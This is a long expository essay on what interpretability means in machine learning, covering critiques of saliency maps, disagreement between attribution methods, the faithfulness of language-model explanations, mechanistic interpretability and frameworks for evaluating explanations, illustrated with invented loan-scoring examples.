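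Another test checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot help anyone find faults in the trained network. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Failing the test on one set of images therefore does not prove that a method is useless on all images.

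Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model's reasoning, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. They want researchers to identify the models, tasks and inputs for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

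In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stricter conclusion from the same fact. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. She argues that if the second model matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box, and that otherwise it must be wrong about some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10% cannot trust it in any particular case.

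Rudin's next premise is that an explanation can be unfaithful even when its outputs match the model's. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in American data. A second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, and a defendant might then be told that his race led the first model to predict an arrest, although race is not one of its inputs. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

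Explanations may also leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how those parts supported one label over the other.

These premises show only that explanations are risky. Rudin's conclusion that people should use inherently interpretable models instead also requires such models to be accurate enough. She argues that they usually are when the data are tables of meaningful facts. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but she reports that three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict arrests equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read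 the models helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. She has not met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though she allows that one may exist.

The weakest step in Rudin's argument is the claim that an incomplete explanation must be wrong. The lender could tell the applicant it refused for a score of 3, "With one late payment instead of two, you would have been approved." That statement is true, because the score would have been 7, though it is far from a complete description of the model. The argument works against a second model that people use in place of the first, but less well against a limited statement about one decision that someone has checked by running the model.

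Jacovi and Goldberg also object to the other half of the proposal, describing inherent interpretability as a claim that researchers must verify. Attention, a mechanism in language models that gives some words more weight than others, once seemed to show directly which words mattered, but later studies cast doubt on this. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that one reason is that earlier layers may have mixed information from several words before the network computes the attention weights, so a high weight at one position need not mean that the word there was important. They add that many companies lack the expertise to build specialized interpretable models, and so choose between basic ones, which may be less accurate, and ready-made black boxes. These objections are weak against a three-rule model for predicting arrests, because anyone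 can check it in full.

Zerilli rejects the standard itself. He argues that when a machine takes over a human official's job, people should initially judge its explanations as they would judge the official's. If a council bans tall buildings, residents expect it to give the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, not scans of the members' brains. In his view, a good explanation is brief and lets people predict what the decision-maker will do in other cases. He thinks such an explanation may be highly idealized and need not match the internal process.

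Zerilli gives the example of a parole model that appears to treat prisoners as high-risk if their offence is rated above 8 out of 10 and they are older than 21, or if they have too many earlier offences. Anyone who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 will count as low-risk, and can argue about whether the rules are fair. Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper explanation when a model malfunctions, when a brief explanation predicts its decisions badly, or when the model is so simple that its operations barely amount to a decision. He also accepts that some correlations are so puzzling that knowing the model relied on them does not settle whether its decision was justified.

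Rudin and Zerilli disagree most clearly about the explanation that cites race. Zerilli concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading if the model had no input for race, but considers it valuable as long as it predicts the scores accurately, because it reveals a real pattern in how the model treats people. That is a good reason for a researcher studying discrimination to use the explanation, but it does not help a defendant whose criminal record contains a mistake, because the explanation would not show him that the record affected his score. He needs to know which inputs the model used, and an explanation can predict the scores accurately without identifying them.

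### When explanation methods disagree

If explanations accurately reflected the model, different methods should explain the same prediction in similar ways. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

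The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, four that use gradients, and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction among the inputs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in partly opposite orders, giving a negative correlation. For news articles, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method rated most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists.

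For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the pieces they rated. LIME and KernelSHAP, which rated whole patches of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two gradient methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 67% of the time. Their reasons for choosing a method included the theory behind it, how recent it was, and whether its explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.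 The sample is small, but choosing an explanation because it matches one's intuition selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods has made a mistake. Several correct calculations conflict even on the short loan score. Here is how three of them treat the applicant with four years in the job and one late payment:

| Method | Years in job | Late payments |
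|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −4 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 8 | −4 |
| SHAP, with a reference applicant who has five years in the job and no late payments | −2 | −4 |

The gradient gives the effect on the score of one more year in the job or one more late payment. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the number of points that each input adds to this applicant's score. SHAP compares the applicant with someone who has been in their job a year longer, so the same four years lower the score. Anyone who asked only which input was "most important" would get two different answers from the table, even though the whole model can be written on one line.

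Later research has mostly explained the disagreement this way. Sarpong and Commey conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that every method for dividing credit among inputs relies on assumptions, and that methods often disagree because they compute different quantities. They want papers to report choices such as the reference point along with the explanation.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between methods to two features of the problem, one of which is interaction between inputs. Suppose part of a model computes 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, this part contributes 6. A method that averages over both values of x₂ gives x₁ no importance, because 6 and −6 cancel out, while a method that keeps x₂ at its actual value gives x₁ the full 6. Herbinger and colleagues divide the data into regions where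 such interactions are small. In the region where x₂ is 1, both methods give 6.

The other source of disagreement is how methods handle correlated inputs. Some methods change each input separately, which can create impossible cases such as pregnant men. Others account for how inputs vary together. Watson argues that the two approaches suit different questions. Someone who suspects a diagnostic model of racial bias needs to know what the model does with race, so they should change that input alone. A doctor who trusts the model and wants to learn about the disease needs an explanation consistent with how the body works. On this view, "faithful" is ambiguous unless we specify whether the explanation should be faithful to the model or to the world.

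Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and a popular gradient method can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The proof covers models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, and tasks such as finding out what change would reverse a decision. They recommend stating the task exactly and then running the model repeatedly. For example, if a refused applicant wonders whether another year in the job would help, the bank can run the model again with five years instead of four, without needing a list of important inputs.

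Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that the explanations could disagree. Rudin's example of race and criminal history shows that two models can reach the same predictions from different inputs, in which case their explanations should differ. Some tests of faithfulness would count the disagreement against SHAP, because they are based on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

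Even a small change in how data is represented can also alter explanations substantially. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed and replaced exact ages with age groups. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP explanation changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. When the researchers reran each method without changing anything, LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's. A bank that gave customers such explanations could change the stated reasons for a decision by changing how it records age.

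### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain its own output. For example, the same network can decide on a loan application and write the paragraph that justifies the decision. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model has this text available when it produces the answer, which might make the text seem more trustworthy than a justification written afterwards. But the answer may depend on the many calculations in the network that never appear in the text.

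Madsen and colleagues saw promise in these explanations because the network that writes them could in principle have access to everything that produced the answer, which an outside method like LIME does not. They also saw danger, because developers train models on human judgements of what a good explanation looks like. The people making those judgements cannot see how the model works, so the training rewards plausibility. In 2024 Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that the explanations were faithful and knew of no method that would make them so.

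More recent research has produced better tests of whether explanations are faithful, but no general answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that draws on studies from 2025 and 2026, concludes that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the answer. Researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. These measures may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and their results can vary between tasks and models. For instance, evidence that a model explains its arithmetic faithfully would not show that it gives its real reasons for refusing a loan.

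Suppose the model's written explanation for refusing an application is that the applicant made two late payments. The bank can test this by removing the late payments from the file, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again several times. If the model still refuses every time, the late payments were not necessary for the refusal, and the bank should doubt the stated reason. If it now approves, the late payments did affect the output. This test compares only outputs, so checking whether the written steps correspond to steps inside the network requires examining the network's internal computations.

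Researchers treat this kind of writing as part of interpretability, though not under every definition. Madsen and colleagues present self-explaining models as a possible new paradigm for the field, and the 2026 thesis studies chains of thought alongside older methods that highlight important words. Under Lipton's post-hoc sense, the language model's paragraph, like the loan officer's, qualifies if it gives the applicant useful information. Sarpong and Commey would not count it, because they define interpretability as how well a person can predict, audit or modify a model from its structure alone. With the language model, the bank can submit the same application a hundred times with one fact changed, which it could not do with a loan officer who remembers the file.

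## Knowledge of a network's internal mechanisms

A bank can learn that late payments affected a language model's decision by deleting them from the application and rerunning the model, but this doesn't show how they affected it. To find out how, researchers have to find the computations inside the network that produce its behaviour. This is a third sense of interpreting a network, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability.

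The short loan score, the huge linear model and the deep decision tree have no hidden mechanism to find, because the formula or tree is the mechanism, however tedious it is to read. But the language model's developers can print every weight and every intermediate number and still not know which of them matter for a refusal, or what they represent. The loan officer's brain is even harder to study, because nobody can record all of it or rerun a decision with one part switched off, as researchers can with a network.

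### How the term arose

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. Most machine learning research then concerned images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which were drawing growing criticism. Olah has confirmed that he coined the term to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps. The group wanted to know what a network did with the pixels that a saliency map marks, so they looked for circuits, which are groups of connected units that together do a particular job. For example, they found that a network trained to label photographs detected cars by combining internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

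Some of the group later moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues there gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, comparing it to reverse engineering. A compiled program is a list of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. A programmer who has only the compiled version may work backwards to source code, in which the variables have names and the steps make sense. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do the same for a network's weights. The comparison is imperfect because a person wrote the source code of most compiled programs, whereas nobody wrote a readable version of a network, so there may not be one, or there may be several.

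### Four uses of the term

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers now use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. The narrow technical definition covers research that finds the causal mechanisms that turn a network's input into its output, at the level of the numbers computed in between. The broad technical definition covers any study of a network's internals, even one that does not establish causes. The narrow cultural definition covers any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety, regardless of its methods. The broad cultural definition covers all research on AI interpretability, especially that of language models.

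A well-known discovery about language models shows how these uses differ. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sequence ABABA, where A and B stand for any two tokens, a model can predict that B comes next. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic explained this in 2022 by induction heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and here two kinds of head work together:

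1. At each position, one head looks at the token just before and records what it was. The Bs in the second and fourth positions are now marked as following an A.
2. At the final A, another head searches for earlier positions marked as following an A. It finds the two Bs and copies them forward, which makes B the likely next token.

By the same steps, a model given a loan file that mentions "Priya Raman" early on can complete a later "Priya" with "Raman". Researchers can test this explanation by switching off one of the heads and checking whether the prediction gets worse.

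The table compares this discovery with three other kinds of research, all by people outside the mechanistic community:

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Switching off units to see whether a model's grammar suffers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reporting that a unit is active whenever a noun is plural | no | yes | no | yes |
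| Testing a model with thousands of questions | no | no | no | yes |

Induction heads fit all four uses, but some researchers argue for a stricter definition, in which a mechanistic explanation must give a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Induction heads are only one part of that path. The explanation would also have to cover how the model recognizes ABABA as a repeating pair, and how it gets from attending to the earlier Bs to predicting another. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this standard would exclude most early work in the field, and that few researchers have adopted it. As a definition of the field, it describes a goal that researchers have rarely reached, but it makes sense for someone who has to guarantee what a model will do, because the unexplained parts could contain a fault.

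### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means the explanation is about the neural network alone. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also needs a rule for choosing among those tokens and may include a search tool or several models. Someone who explains a chatbot's loan decision by reading its chain of thought is explaining the system, so the explanation does not meet this condition.

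An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation gives a cause and an effect at each step, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. They also suggest that a theory about why networks come to use some circuits rather than others is not ontic, because it relies on a hypothetical quantity called circuit efficiency. Such a theory may still help people predict what a network will do.

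A causal-mechanistic explanation must show step by step how one thing leads to the next. Correlations do not qualify. Reports of shark attacks may help predict ice cream sales, but only because hot weather increases both. Stating a purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, does not qualify either, and neither does citing a general law, such as that metals expand when heated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow no gaps in the chain of causes, so applied strictly, this condition would also exclude the induction-head account.

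Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain the remaining condition, falsifiability, in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*. They call an explanation falsifiable if it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong. Suppose someone claims that a network refused an applicant because it sensed a risk, and would make the same claim whatever the network did next. No experiment could count against this explanation, so it is not falsifiable.

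Ayonrinde and Jaburi see some value in research that fails these conditions, but they want a separate name for it so that people can compare what different methods achieve.

### Matching the steps as well as the output

Under this definition, researchers are trying to describe the steps that a network actually takes. A tiny invented network shows why matching its outputs is not enough. A bank wants to flag joint applications that only one of the two applicants has signed. Let a be 1 if the first applicant has signed and 0 if not, and let b be the same for the second. The network has two units in its middle layer:

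r = a + b

s = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

It flags the application if r − 2s is at least 1.

| Who signed | r | s | r − 2s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no flag |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | flag |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1 | flag |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | no flag |

The network might check whether at least one applicant has signed and whether both have, then flag the file if only the first check succeeds. Or it might check for the first applicant's signature without the second's, then for the second's without the first's, and flag the file if it finds either. Both explanations give the right output in every row, but only the first fits the units, because r is above zero exactly when at least one person has signed and s exactly when both have. The second would require some unit to respond differently depending on which applicant had signed, and neither r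 nor s does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that, over a stated range of inputs, the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). Researchers can therefore measure how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg say it should.

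People can choose how strictly to read the word "closely". When both applicants have signed, r is 2, so strictly speaking it counts signatures. Someone who only cares whether r is above zero can describe it as detecting at least one signature, while someone who needs its exact value has to describe it as a counter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. A very precise explanation includes a lot of noise. A less precise one may be enough to steer a model, but not to guarantee that it is safe.

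### Whether the criteria pick out one explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a single ideal explanation, which researchers try to recover. They adapt an argument philosophers use to defend the existence of electrons. If electrons did not exist, it would be a miracle that theories about them predict so much so well. Similarly, they argue, a network that succeeds on new data must contain something that corresponds to real patterns in the world. This is a reason to think the network contains something to discover, but it does not show that only one description of it is correct. *Evaluating Explanations* itself begins with two research teams who proposed inconsistent but apparently valid mechanisms for how the same model performs an algorithmic task.

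In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a unique explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations, and trained them on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. Their main example was XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network that learned it had two middle layers of three units each.

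The team first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network in every possible combination and running what remained as a network of its own. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret these circuits by reading each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that agreed with the unit's activations at every step. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

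They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. For this they used a stricter test, which swaps values between inputs. In the signature network, for example, one could take a file that both applicants have signed and replace s with its value from a file that only one has signed. Then r − 2s becomes 2, and the network flags the file. The "at least one" and "both" explanation predicts this, because the swap leaves "at least one" true and makes "both" false. An algorithm passes perfectly if every swap affects it and the network in the same way. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed in the same network, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to its units.

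These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where the network carries it out. But two different algorithms passed, so the criteria do not determine how this network computes XOR.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the middle layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The true numbers are higher, because the team could not search the larger circuits. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped after four functions.

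Adding two units to the signature network shows how one network can contain several perfect circuits:

p = a − b, or 0 if that is negative

q = b − a, or 0 if that is negative

The network now flags a file if p + q + r − 2s is at least 1. This total is 2 when exactly one applicant has signed and 0 otherwise, so the decisions are the same as before. The network carries out both of the algorithms described earlier, one with p and q and the other with r and s. If someone deletes either pair, the other still makes every decision correctly, so each pair can serve as a backup. Researchers have also found backups in real language models, where some attention heads take over when others are switched off.

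### Evidence from language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. Two studies from 2026 found related problems in small language models.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps to answer. For one about *The Lion King*, a model had to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen units with those from a simpler question that asked only for the main character. Across three models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random units never did.

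Yavuz's next test suggests that this search did not isolate a single mechanism. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few units were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. The study tested groups of units and did not recover complete circuits.

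Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that an intervention can have a real effect and still mislead. Setting 12 units to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. The model relied on the 12 units, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, the answers barely changed, because the activations were nearly the same whatever the question. From the zeroing result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the units store facts about capitals.

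Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a model. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices analysts must make, including how to switch off a component and how to measure the result, using only settings from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale's program turned each circuit into a short statement about how many components it involved and whether they were mostly in the early, middle or late layers.

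Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the disagreement rate fell to 27%. At equal sizes the circuits were more consistent than random ones, so the methods do detect something. The study covers only one small model and one task. Its problem also differs from the one in the XOR network, where several explanations passed the same test, because here reasonable analysts reached different explanations by choosing different tests.

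### Whether there has to be only one

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. If it lets people predict and control a model, they may not mind that another explanation works equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network need not have one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and the right level depends on what they want to know. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a model's outputs may divide the model differently from one who wants to detect deception. Williams and colleagues therefore judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

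Their view fits the two descriptions of r, that it counts signatures and that it detects whether there is at least one, because both are true at different levels of detail. It fits the XOR results less well, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the kind of simplification the same and still found rival explanations. The statements about early and late layers are also hard to treat as two views of one mechanism.

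Rival explanations may agree on every input researchers have tested but disagree on a new one. In the four-unit network, the circuit containing p and q is one of two that correctly predict the result for every file with clear signatures. Suppose the bank's scanner records an illegible signature as 0.5, and both signatures on a file are illegible. Then p and q are both 0, so someone who had found only that circuit would expect no flag. But r is 1 and s is 0, so the total is 1 and the network flags the file.

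As one remedy, Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify anything it leaves out. This would rule out both two-unit circuits and favour the explanation that the network checks the signatures in two ways. Choosing the simplest circuit would not decide between the two circuits, since they are the same size. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the team's experiments either.

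In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity and success in predicting new data. Another virtue is being hard to vary, which they define with the score

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability of the observed data given the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. An explanation fails this test if it has a clause that adds complexity without improving the fit, because removing that clause would raise the score. But each explanation is compared only with close variants, so several very different explanations could be hard to vary.

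### Whether a person has to understand the mechanism

Recent surveys disagree on what mechanistic interpretability includes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require mechanistic analysis to examine the inside of the model and to establish causes by changing something there. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms", and they include methods that only observe. If a researcher found units that are active whenever a loan file mentions late payments, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka could count this as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues would not do so until the researcher had altered those units and seen the effect on the model's output. Even then, they warn, changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than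 identifying its mechanism precisely.

The two surveys also imply different answers to whether a correct description of a mechanism counts as interpretability if nobody can understand it. It would not satisfy Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, because their definition requires a translation that people can follow. Barez and colleagues do not mention understanding in their two requirements, and they allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. Yet they describe the field's methods as "largely human-centric", because researchers want mechanisms that people can reason about.

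Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions don't refer to a person either. For any input, a computer can print a complete record of the network's calculations. This record concerns only the model, describes numbers that are actually inside it, leaves no gaps, and would be proved wrong by a single incorrect step, so it seems to meet all four conditions. It is also the only correct record, since the network performed exactly those calculations. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want an explanation to compress what the network does into something a person can understand, so someone must again choose what to leave out.

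Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this may not always be possible. A network might rely on what they call alien concepts, which people could never understand even with help. If such concepts are common and important, they write, the project of interpretability may be fundamentally flawed. They conjecture the opposite, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form says that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, and the weak form says that they could understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids, so a concept that nobody understands today need not be alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no evidence that either form is true.

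A mechanism built from alien concepts could therefore meet their four conditions and still not give anyone the understanding they want from interpretability. It would also fall short of the 2021 comparison with reverse engineering, in which the goal was source code that a human can read. A bank might still use the mechanism, for example in software that detects the activations that precede a mistaken refusal, but the loan officer could not use it to tell an applicant what went wrong.

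## Interpretable to whom, and for what purpose

An engineer and a loan applicant may need different things from the same model, so several definitions treat interpretability as a relation between a model, a person and the person's goal. Under these definitions, whether a deep decision tree is interpretable depends on who will read it and why.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They took most of this from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and added "to a human". The definition leaves open what counts as an explanation, and they admit that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of one. They propose experiments to find out which explanations work.

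They complained that researchers supported claims of interpretability too loosely. Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a whole type of model, such as linear models with few inputs, interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model of that type. Both approaches rely on people knowing interpretability when they see it. That may be enough for an obvious case like the short loan score, but it gives no way to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few typical examples.

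Lipton had traced the need for interpretability to the gap between a model's test results and the real consequences of using it. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace it to incompleteness, meaning that the developers could not write down everything they wanted from the model. For instance, a program might choose treatments that lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drugs. A lender might want fair decisions but have no complete definition of fairness to give the training algorithm. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and scientists who want knowledge from a model cannot specify in advance what that knowledge is. Even two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, and people have to settle those conflicts case by case.

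Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers who combine several readings of a missile's position can calculate how large their error is likely to be, but they cannot calculate the error caused by leaving a consideration out of the problem. An explanation may expose such an omission. For example, a doctor who learns that a program looked only at cholesterol can see what is missing.

Some models therefore do not need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention programs that sort mail by postal code and systems that prevent aircraft collisions. People can do without explanations if mistakes do little harm, or if long study and use have given them good reason to trust the system. A model may also need to be interpretable for one purpose but not another. An insurer could rely largely on test data for the pneumonia model, but a hospital could not. But people have to judge whether a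 problem is complete before they know what they have overlooked. In the original pneumonia study, the researchers noticed the asthma pattern and missed two others.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test interpretability, according to who takes part and what they do. The loan examples here are invented:

| Evaluation | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
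| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without an explanation, and researchers count the model's mistakes that they catch |
| Human-grounded | Anyone | A simplified task | Members of the public read an explanation and predict whether the model will approve |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A measurement that stands in for human judgement | Researchers count the model's inputs |

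Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure how well the system serves its purpose. If a program gives students hints with their homework, researchers can check whether the students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to compare the program's explanations with ones written by people. A loan officer who catches more errors with the program's explanation than with none might catch even more with a colleague's. These experiments are expensive, and doctors or loan officers have little time for them.

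Human-grounded tests are cheaper. Researchers can show people two explanations and ask which is better, ask them to predict the model's output, or ask what change to the input would produce a different output. One established test of this kind is used on programs that group words into topics. People see a topic's words with one unrelated word mixed in, and if they can pick it out, they have probably understood the topic. Asking which explanation is better is the weakest of these tests, because it measures only how plausible an explanation seems.

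Functionally-grounded tests are the least expensive to run but provide the weakest evidence. Counting inputs shows that the short loan score is simpler than the huge linear model, but the count is evidence of interpretability only if someone has already shown that people cope better with fewer inputs. Whether they do may also depend on the task. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model's output were no better at correcting its mistakes. Evidence that a measurement works for one task therefore does not justify using it for another.

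To find out which results carry over from one task to another, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did that task with the help of that method. Statistical analysis could then reveal which tasks require similar explanations. They suspect that the relevant factors include whether the person wants to understand the whole model or one decision, which part of the problem is incomplete, how much time the person has, and how experienced they are. A nurse trying to prevent a medical error and a moderator checking a post for abuse may need similar explanations, because each must decide one case quickly. A scientist studying a large genetic dataset can spend hours on the model's output. The proposal would be slow to carry out, since every cell needs its own experiment.

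### Predicting the result and understanding the cause

"Understandable terms" could mean several things. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), Been Kim, Khanna and Koyejo had used a narrower definition, calling a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defined interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. He thought researchers had neglected decades of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another.

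A person can meet Kim and colleagues' standard without meeting Miller's. Suppose a lender keeps the short loan score secret, and a broker sends it many applications from workers at a factory that opened six months ago. Nobody there can score more than 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, so the lender refuses them all. The broker learns to predict every refusal correctly, but wrongly believes the lender distrusts the factory. A worker who acted on this belief and moved to another firm would start at zero years in the job and score at most 3. A worker who stayed and reached one year in the job, with no late payments, would score 5 and get the loan.

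Conversely, a person can understand one decision without being able to predict others. A bank that uses the deep decision tree might show an applicant the 20 questions and answers that led it to refuse her. She then knows exactly why she was refused. But if her brother would answer the first question differently, his application goes into the other half of the tree, and she cannot predict the result.

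Prediction is easier to test because researchers only have to count correct answers. The broker would correctly predict the result of every application from the factory. But Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about what change would alter the output would reveal his mistake, because he would recommend a new employer. Questions about changes therefore test knowledge of causes better than predictions on familiar cases do, and people also found them harder in the experiments with aliens and wines. Which standard matters depends on the purpose. The broker can decide where to send applications without knowing the cause, but he needs to know it to give the workers good advice.

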